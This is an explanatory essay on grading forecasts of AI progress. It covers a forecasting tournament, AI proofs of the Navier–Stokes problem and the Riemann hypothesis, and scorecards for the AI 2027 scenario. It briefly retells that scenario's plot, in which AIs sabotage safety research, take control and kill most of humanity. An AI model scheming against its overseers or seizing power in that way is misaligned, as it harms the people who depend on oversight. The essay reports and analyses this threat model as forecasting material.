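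Other crowd forecasts that seem to be about the same medal used different criteria. In early 2025, the median date on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) was December 2025. The median on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was April 2026. The second question stayed open after Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, because neither had released its system as open source. Scoring its forecasts against that result would therefore judge them by the wrong criteria.

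### Whether short-run skill carries over

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their beliefs about long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

These results count against two popular arguments about whose estimates of AI risk deserve more trust. Superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts on these questions, which weakens the case for trusting their low estimates because of their better record. The experts were less wrong about AI progress, which is a reason to prefer their forecasts of what AI will be able to do. It is a weaker reason to trust their higher estimates of risk, because participants who were accurate in the short run did not generally share the experts' view of the danger.

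The main reason may be that people who disagreed about 2100 mostly agreed about 2024. Karger's team compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried, and found that their short-run forecasts were similar, so the outcomes could hardly show which side was right. Karger suggests that a flat line and the early part of an exponential curve look alike, so observers cannot yet tell which they are on. In their 2025 paper, he and his co-authors offer another explanation, which is that people may look harder for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will soon be able to prove them wrong.

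The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for better questions in the later project with 22 people. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Together they searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants expected the best of these to close the gap by only about one percentage point. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were 30% and 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when the harm would come, which forecasts for 2030 can hardly settle.

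The lack of correlation does not prove that short-run skill is useless for long-run forecasts, because the test had so few questions that luck mattered a great deal. Suppose 38 independent events each have a 10% chance, and one forecaster correctly says 10% while another says 5%. The second will get the better Brier score about a quarter of the time. If the events either all happen or all fail to happen, the second will win 90% of the time. The tournament's questions fell between these extremes, since several concerned the same technology.

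The participants' skills also varied too little to reliably reveal a connection with their views about AI risk. Suppose skill at short-run forecasting correlates at 0.5 with those views in the whole population. If skill varied only 30% as much among the participants, the correlation among them would be about 0.17. If three quarters of the variation in their scores was also luck, the measured correlation would fall to about 0.09. In a sample of 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so the institute could easily have missed a real connection.

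Track records still help screen out poor forecasters, since the public did so much worse, but they do not help much in choosing between two groups of good ones. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to study whether the benefits of science outweigh the dangers it creates, and his results depended heavily on which group he believed. Karger advises people facing this choice to do the calculation with both groups' figures and to be unsure of the conclusion if it changes.

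### The questions due in 2030

The next large set of questions is due to be answered in 2030. They include the share of adults in the labour force in rich countries, the size of the software industry, solar and wind power's share of electricity, and the number of deadly health emergencies. Some concern AI's effects on the economy, which are closer to what people disagree about than scores on a mathematics test are.

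One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts gave it 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91, or 1.09 to 1. A related question is when a single AI system will pass a list of tests much like those in Metaculus's questions about AGI. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% range that began in 2035, while the experts' median was 2046 and their range began in 2029. If such a system exists by 2030, it will have arrived before the superforecasters' range begins.

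The answers will also show whether people who forecast well two or three years ahead forecast well eight years ahead. A weak connection would be more informative than a strong one, because if skill faded within eight years, there would be little reason to expect it to last for 78. If skill persisted, forecasters with good records would deserve somewhat more trust in their forecasts for the 2030s and 2040s, but 2100 would still be far beyond any period they had been tested on.

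## Forecasts that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem

The Olympiad problems on which forecasters underestimated AI are written for school students and have known answers. In 2025 forecasters also gave probabilities for a much harder milestone, that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute presented these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

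Two other Millennium Prize Problems are relevant here. The Navier–Stokes problem is to determine whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down, with the speed growing without limit in a finite time. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size.

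The problems make a good milestone for several reasons. The institute chose them long before modern AI, for purposes that had nothing to do with testing it, and no machine could have found the answers in a textbook. Mathematicians also expected the solutions to need new ideas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created" for the Riemann hypothesis. Some people treated that problem as a warning sign. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove it, and that mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems", according to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

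### What forecasters expected

In August and September 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert gave 60% for 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. For 2030, the median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

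Those two medians appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview with Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP. He gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He noted that the problems had existed for about a century on average and that mathematicians had solved one of the seven. At that rate of one solution in roughly 700 problem-years, there would be only a 4% or 5% chance of solving another of the remaining six by the end of 2030. So even the panel, with its 20% forecast, was allowing for a large effect from AI.

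Mayland's estimate was higher mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. That period ended in mid-2026, about two months before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Hassabis was wrong about the company, but his date was far closer than those of most forecasters. Traders had become doubtful about DeepMind by March 2026, when they gave it a 13% chance in Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* market.

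Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions that any user can write. In July 2025, its market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31%. Another of its markets, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, had the years 2025 to 2029 at 55% that month. The two markets had almost identical rules, so at least one of those prices was wrong, whatever AI went on to do. The second market had far fewer traders, so its price could easily be inaccurate.

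Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) set a stricter condition and got later dates. The median moved from December 2033 in January 2025 to December 2035 in June 2026, while the event was getting closer. The expected wait grew from about nine years to nine and a half. A forecaster who treats each uneventful year as evidence for a later date would make the same change, so a sensible rule for revising forecasts can still make them less accurate. Fewer than twenty people had answered, so a few of them could also have moved the median.

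AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 had expected an even longer wait, estimating that AI would be able to solve such a problem in 27 years, or about 2050.

Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis alone were the furthest off. In November 2025, the Metaculus median for a proof by a human or machine was December 2059. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a similar forecast was in the 2040s in July 2026 and had moved to 2035 just before the proof. He adds that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier. Tao suggested 2050 about a month before the announcement.

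### The two proofs

OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026. As OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains, its system proved that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. (Mathematicians call this a singularity, and here too the infinity means that the equations no longer describe anything real.) The official problem lists four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them settles it. OpenAI's system proved C and D. The institute had published that list in 2000, so nobody could object afterwards that a fluid under an outside force should not count.

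A group of AI agents, with about 10,000 working at once, found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI started the first agents. Rewriting the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, took another 17 hours.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Instead of a conventional paper he released 17 million lines of Lean code, which Williams thinks is more than people had ever written in the language. No person could check that much by reading it. The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

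- The statement of the hypothesis is the one in Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics in Lean, which experts had already examined.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

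The third check matters because a flawless proof of a slightly different theorem would not prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Sutherland (2026) ran his own tests and found, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the conclusion as an assumption.

### Scores if both proofs count

The table scores the forecasts above and two others, assuming for now that both proofs count as AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Lower scores are better. In November 2025, Metaculus users gave 38% to isinlor's (2020) question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* In 2026, according to Williams, LEAP's superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve an additional problem by the end of the year.

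| Forecast | Probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, by 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Manifold, 2025–2029 | 55% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Mayland, by 2030 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Metaculus, next problem falls to AI | 38% | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Manifold, before 2030 | 31% | 0.48 | 1.17 |
| Metaculus, AI working independently, before 2030 | 26.5% | 0.54 | 1.33 |
| LEAP experts, by 2030 | 20.4% | 0.63 | 1.59 |
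| LEAP superforecasters, another problem by end of 2026 | 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |

Only the first two beat 0.25, the score for a forecast of 50%. But nearly all these forecasts concern the same surprise, so the table is weak evidence that the forecasters are badly calibrated in general. A little earlier, in late 2024, Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that AI would succeed by the middle of 2025, in answer to *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question by clearthis and Caracoa. No AI did, so their cautious forecast got an almost perfect score.

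The scores also don't fully reflect how early the event came. If the experts' 20.4% probability is spread evenly from the survey to the end of 2030, about 4 percentage points fall in the first year, when OpenAI announced its proof.

The worst forecast came from Claude. Asked how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". The forecast's logarithmic score is 7.6. When Claude later reviewed its mistakes, the largest was failing to consider that somebody might be asking because the proof already existed, a mistake human forecasters also make.

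### What counts as solving, and who solved it

The scores depend heavily on whether "solved" has its official meaning. Mayland explains that LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025, and he was pleased that this detail let him go so low. His Brier score for that forecast will almost certainly be 0.0004 under LEAP's rule, but it would be 0.96, close to the worst possible, if the proofs of 2026 counted immediately.

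The panel's forecast for 2030 is still unresolved for the same reason. A paper that appears by the end of 2028 could satisfy the two-year rule in time, but the institute took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture. If it takes as long again, the experts' forecast of 20.4% will score 0.04 instead of 0.63. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute calls Alpöge's announcement historic but expects an "arduous" journey to human understanding of the proof, and defends the "unhurried" pace of its evaluation. Mayland suspects that the institute's rules held the panel's forecasts down, so the experts' low forecasts may partly reflect the expected delay in recognising a proof rather than doubts about AI.

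Other questions use different rules, including Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?*, which stood at 39% in May 2025:

| Question | AI's part in the work | Required acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Solves or "substantially assists" | Clay Institute |
| Metaculus | "Operating independently" | Peer-reviewed journal |
| Manifold, before 2030 | People add no new mathematical insight | Peer-reviewed paper or Clay Institute |
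| Manifold, before 2032 | "Principal solver" | Peer-reviewed journal and general acceptance |

None of these questions should resolve as "yes" based on the announcements alone. OpenAI published its proof on its own website, and Alpöge released code. Journal acceptance is still missing and could come later, but it wouldn't establish how much of the work the AI did.

LEAP's condition is the easiest to meet. It requires that five specialists would agree that the AI's contribution is original, important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI". They would very likely agree for either proof. Even a complete human proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not show that people could have produced Claude's. Alessandro Maria Masullo has a manuscript of more than 900 pages on the hypothesis, written without AI, but says it is far from ready.

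It is much harder to say whether the AI worked "independently" on the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's staff gave groups of agents different versions of the problem. When some agents unexpectedly solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved others over to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used another AI tool to collect the groups' best ideas and pass them on. The staff's role was more like a research director's than a mathematician's, since the ideas came from the agents. But the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the result as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI in the headline and "mathematicians at OpenAI" in the summary underneath.

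A dispute about training data also makes the forecasts harder to judge. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year and put their drafts into OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the two men's use of its products helped improve its models. Manifold's rules for the 2030 market allow people to supply only publicly available training data, so a strict judge could reject the proof on that ground.

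The Riemann proof is more famous but is weaker evidence that Claude worked independently. Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His guidance was a new mathematical insight from a person, so the proof should fail Manifold's test for 2030 and probably Metaculus's too. Claude might still qualify as the "principal solver" under the rules for 2032.

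In 2025, distinguishing an AI that works alone from one that works with a mathematician probably seemed pedantic, because neither could solve these problems. The answers to several forecasting questions now depend on this distinction. Question writers could have avoided much of the trouble by asking separately when a computer-checked proof would exist, when the Clay Institute would accept it, and whether a named panel would give AI most of the credit. The first question would have been resolved within days of each proof.

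### From a theorem to an intelligence explosion

Eliezer Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compares the proof to a company's announcement that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%. That isn't enough for a weapon, but the same process may soon go further. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, agrees, and expects AI to be capable enough at AI research to start a spiral of self-improvement within months. He points out that AI also made great advances that year in software engineering and cybersecurity, which have much in common with AI research.

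Williams takes this view seriously but thinks it could be "totally wrong", because the ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics is unusual because a proof checker can quickly and easily test whether an argument works, which lets an AI learn from an enormous number of attempts, whereas nobody can check a wedding plan that way.

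These positions are closer than they sound, since Yudkowsky's claim covers only what can be tested. The disagreement is about whether AI research is testable enough. AI research is partly testable, though less so than a theorem. Researchers can measure whether a new training method gives a better model, but each trial may take weeks and a lot of computing power, and a model can do well on a test without being better at anything else.

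How much the proof should change anyone's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, and a milestone can be a huge surprise and still have a small one. Suppose someone thought in 2025 that there was a 10% chance of an intelligence explosion by 2030, and about a 4% chance that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. Those two beliefs are compatible with very different views of how the events are connected:

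| View of mathematical skill | Chance of the proof if an explosion is coming by 2030 | Chance of the proof if not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an explosion after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries over to AI research almost fully | 40% | 0.4% | 100 | 92% |
| Carries over in part | 20% | 2.7% | 7.4 | 45% |
| Mostly separate | 8% | 4% | 2 | 18% |

People with any of these views would have been equally astonished by the proof, but it makes one of them nearly certain of an explosion and hardly changes another's estimate. The fact that forecasters were wrong by decades therefore does not help to choose a row. Someone who thinks the proof makes an explosion nearly certain has to believe that such a proof without an explosion was almost impossible, at 0.4%. That is a strong claim, because chess also once seemed to require general intelligence, and the machine that beat the world champion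 in 1997 could do little else. Someone who thinks the proof means little has to believe that it was almost as likely without an explosion on the way as with one. That is also hard to defend, since the systems that prove theorems in 2026 can write software too, which no chess program could.

A company that tries many famous problems and announces only the ones it solves will look more capable than it is. OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems and then concentrated on the most promising, so its success on Navier–Stokes was partly a matter of selection. Yudkowsky has a good reply to this objection, which is that people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis for three decades beforehand. That would make it better evidence, but the record is thinner than he suggests. Häggström cites a remark by Sutherland, and had also meant to cite a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander until he found that its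 example was P versus NP. Unlike Christiano before the Olympiad, neither Sutherland nor Yudkowsky seems to have said in advance how much a proof should change anyone's estimate.

Others have suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was easier than people thought. Nate Soares, who shares Yudkowsky's fears, accepted this and replied that far more efficient AI methods might be "easier than expected" too. His warning is fair, but it holds only if people overestimate the difficulty of both for the same reason. If the hypothesis was resolved because proofs are easy to check, we can infer little from this about problems that need months of experiments.

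Further theorems won't do much to settle the argument, because both sides now expect them. After the proof, the price of a bet that someone will resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week, according to Patrick McKenzie, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low. When a forecast starts at 5%, the squares of all later revisions should add up to 0.0475 on average, and this revision alone adds at least 0.2. The traders were either very wrong before the proof or too excited after it. If the problem is resolved before 2028, that will be another success for AI in mathematics, but evidence about an intelligence explosion has to come from AI research itself.

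## The AI 2027 scenario and its scorecards

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might take over AI research and set off an intelligence explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group where his co-author Eli Lifland also works. The scenario's stated goal was "predictive accuracy", so it is fair to grade it as a forecast. It places the intelligence explosion in 2027, but it gives so many figures for 2025 and 2026 that people began grading it within months.

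### From coding agents to superintelligence

Lifland summarises the plot in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. During 2025 and 2026 AI agents improve mainly at programming, and by early 2026 they make AI software advance 1.5 times as fast as people could alone. In early 2027 they come close to automating all coding. China steals the leading model from a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which gives both countries a reason to hurry. The AIs then improve themselves, and within about a year they go from automating coding to superintelligence, which here means being much better than the best people at every intellectual task.

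OpenBrain's staff notice signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research. A committee votes on whether to slow down, and the story splits into two endings. If the committee votes to race on, AIs control nearly everything by 2030 and kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. If it votes to slow down for a few months, the company switches to a safer design and people survive, though the authors think this would take luck. The authors considered the race ending more likely.

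AI 2027 gives figures for many of its steps. It predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will make software research 1.9 times as fast as it would otherwise be. It also predicts that the leading company will reach annual revenue of $55 billion and a value of $2.5 trillion that year.

### A detailed story and a median date

A story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it made ten independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, they would all be right only about 11% of the time (0.8^10). Lifland accepts this, and put the chance that AIs would have the particular goals described in the scenario at perhaps 10% or 20%, but he thinks specific hypotheses are still worth stating.

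Choosing the most likely event at every step also produces an unrealistic story. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something crazy happens. A writer who chose the most likely outcome for each month would never include such an event, but the chance of three years without one is only 33% (0.97^36).

An evaluator should therefore score the claims separately. One false claim makes the story as a whole false but is weak evidence about the others. Each figure with a date can be checked on its own.

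The year in the title is earlier than Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, explained at its launch in *Introducing AI 2027* that this median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on the scenario. Other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning only about a fifth of possible futures would be faster.

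The most likely year can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives an explosion a 10% chance of starting in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the chance of an explosion starting by the end of 2027 is 30%.

If 2028 begins without an intelligence explosion, someone who gave it a 20% chance by then will have a Brier score of 0.04, and the outcome will favour a sceptic who gave it no chance by a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 to 1. Many people will still say that AI 2027 was wrong. Its authors can fairly point to these figures in response, because they disclosed at the start that their median forecasts were later than the scenario's dates.

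### Kokotajlo's story of 2021

Kokotajlo had published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, describing each year up to 2026. More than a year before the release of ChatGPT, he expected companies to spend heavily on large language models and chatbots to become popular. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate territories. He was right about the technology and the spending, but has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

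This is good evidence that Kokotajlo understood where the field was going, but much weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because the 2021 story stops before one begins. He says that AI 2027 extends ordinary trends for about two years and then covers events that are inherently harder to predict.

### The authors' own grade

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, concluded in February that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They call this ratio the pace. A pace of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For a quantity that has reached a certain level,

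pace = (time to reach that level in the scenario) / (time to reach it in reality)

For example, the leading company in the scenario is worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, so the pace was a little over 0.4. (The authors' own figure was 44%.) Here are some of the other results:

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Reality |
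|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of the year | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on how one combines the results. Lifland and Kokotajlo sorted 15 predictions into categories, worked out a pace for each category, and averaged those paces, getting figures between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. If all seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have needed to average only 53% to produce the mean of 75%.

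They preferred categories because they are more uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about how much computing power companies will have. The reason is sensible, and the choice lowered their score, whereas Kurzweil's choices in grading himself usually raised his. They also judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but admitted that some were easy. For instance, the description of how companies train a model to follow written rules was already true when they published it.

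Dividing the time from publication to an event in the scenario by the pace gives a forecast for that event. At a pace of 65%, events that the scenario puts in April 2027, 24 months after publication, would happen after about 37 months (24/0.65), in about May 2028. By the same arithmetic, the explosion, which lasts through 2027 in the scenario, would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

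The pace had since risen to about 75% by July 2026, according to a later note on the same article, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90% in August. At those speeds, the 24 months would take 27 to 34 months.

All these calculations assume that real events are following the same course as the scenario, but more slowly. However, progress in the scenario is fairly ordinary until 2027, when it becomes explosive. If real progress keeps up with the ordinary part, that doesn't show that the explosive part will follow.

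### A grade that fell because the starting point moved

One of the lowest grades, 17%, was for uplift, which is how many times faster AI software research goes with help from AI. Nobody can observe this directly. After the scenario came out, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which open-source programmers took longer to finish their tasks when they were allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. By the new estimate, uplift at the end of 2025 was about the same as the project's original estimate for the start.

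Suppose they first estimated uplift at 1.3 and predicted it would rise to 1.5, then later decided it had risen from 1.1 to 1.3. The increase of 0.2 matches their prediction. But measured against the original figures, uplift has only reached the starting point of 1.3, so the pace is zero.

Lifland and Kokotajlo think the 17% may be too harsh for this reason. It is a fair grade for judging when uplift will reach a given level, since a lower start leaves further to go, but a poor measure of how fast AI improved during 2025. Reporting the level of uplift and its increase separately would have made the difference clear, although both would still have been estimates.

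### Outside graders

Other people's scorecards look more favourable, mainly because they count different things. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, put progress roughly one month behind the scenario, with every prediction for August fulfilled by the end of September. But this means that five months of predicted progress took six months, a pace of 5/6, or about 83%, and these were the easiest predictions to check.

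By April 2026 an independent tracker had sorted 53 predictions from the scenario into six groups. It listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. Its headline figure was that 27 of the 53 were confirmed, ahead or on track. The same list supports several other figures:

| What counts as a success | Out of which predictions | Share |
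|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | All 53 | 26% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | All 53 | 51% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | The 44 that are testable | 61% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | The 31 that are neither emerging nor untestable | 87% |

None of these figures can be compared with the authors' 65%, which measures speed, not the share of predictions that came true. A prediction rated "on track" hasn't come true yet, so it can count as a success for a year and then fail.

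The "ahead" group poses another problem. In the scenario, AI becomes a formidable hacker in early 2027. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown security flaws about a year before that. Strictly, a prediction that comes true a year early has missed its date, but that is hardly evidence that AI 2027 exaggerated the danger. The person who runs the tracker noticed that predictions about security and government generally came true early, while those about AI's abilities ran late.

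The authors listed more misses in August. China had not merged its AI projects, as it does in mid-2026 in the scenario. Their largest error was about public concern over AI, which had barely changed in the poll they had chosen to measure it. They suspected the poll was a bad choice because people seemed to be talking about AI much more. They may be right, but forecasters tend to know people who share their interests, so they choose a poll in advance instead of relying on their own impressions.

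### METR's time horizon

The most closely watched quantity in the scenario is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI models software tasks that people have also done and records how long the people took. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures are how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works, and they don't mean that it could replace an employee for two hours.

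In METR's first results, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024. In January 2026 METR introduced version 1.1 of the measure, which showed a faster recent trend. A forecast made with the old version may be right or wrong only because the measure changed, so Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted for the change when they graded the scenario.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That exceeded the public's median forecast and was within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

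Unlike the panel's forecast, which was probably much too cautious, the scenario was probably much too bold on the same measure. A model trajectory that matches the scenario's speed reaches 120 hours, or about three working weeks, by the end of 2026. If the horizon doubled every four months from its May level of 3.1 hours, it would reach only about 12 hours by then. To reach 120, it would have to double every six or seven weeks.

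It may soon be impossible to tell whose forecast was closer. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that such abilities are also getting harder to measure. METR has added much longer tasks, but someone has to time people doing them, which is slow and expensive when a task takes weeks.

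### A curve that almost ignores its starting point

The authors based part of their original forecast on extending the time horizon until AI could do the work of the best programmers. In one important version of the model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, the total time for all later growth is

d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 10d

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling period, just as population becomes infinite at a fixed date in the 1960 equation. In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, criticised this curve, objecting among other things that the forecast hardly depended on how capable AI was at the start.

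To see why, suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and AI needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year:

| Horizon at the start | Time needed if doublings speed up | Time needed if doublings stay at 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 34 months | 58 months |
| 1 second | 41 months | 103 months |

If each doubling in capability takes less time than the last, making the AI 900 times less capable at the start delays the result by only seven months. The early date therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that doublings speed up, which a handful of data points could hardly establish.

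The authors accepted some of titotal's corrections but defended the assumption. They argued that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. This is plausible, since someone who can manage a project for a month has already learned to plan and recover from mistakes. The argument supports some acceleration, but it doesn't establish the 10% figure. By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues were giving most weight to other methods, partly because people disagreed strongly about this acceleration and their views led to "vastly different predictions".

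The forecasters had also drawn a graph of their forecast incorrectly. In 2025, before the error was known, a reader replying to tdo pointed out that the graph's accelerating curve reached four hours at 80% success by the end of that year, almost ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes, and took this as strong evidence against the model. In the forecasters' February grading, the time horizon had moved at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph but 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model. So the reader was right about the graph, but the model itself had done better, as the forecasters said. The error was still serious because the project aimed to be easy to check, and readers can only test what forecasters publish.

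### From late 2029 to 2027

The AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025 and has revised its dates several times since. It uses the term "automated coder" for an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. These are the median dates for its arrival:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
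| Around the end of 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the first revision. New models had continued the fast trend, and the trend was faster still under METR's version 1.1. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date about six months closer. No outsider could have predicted or checked the change, because it was his judgement about what the measurements mean.

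The August forecast relied mainly on how much AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the method assumes that the excess of this speed-up over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

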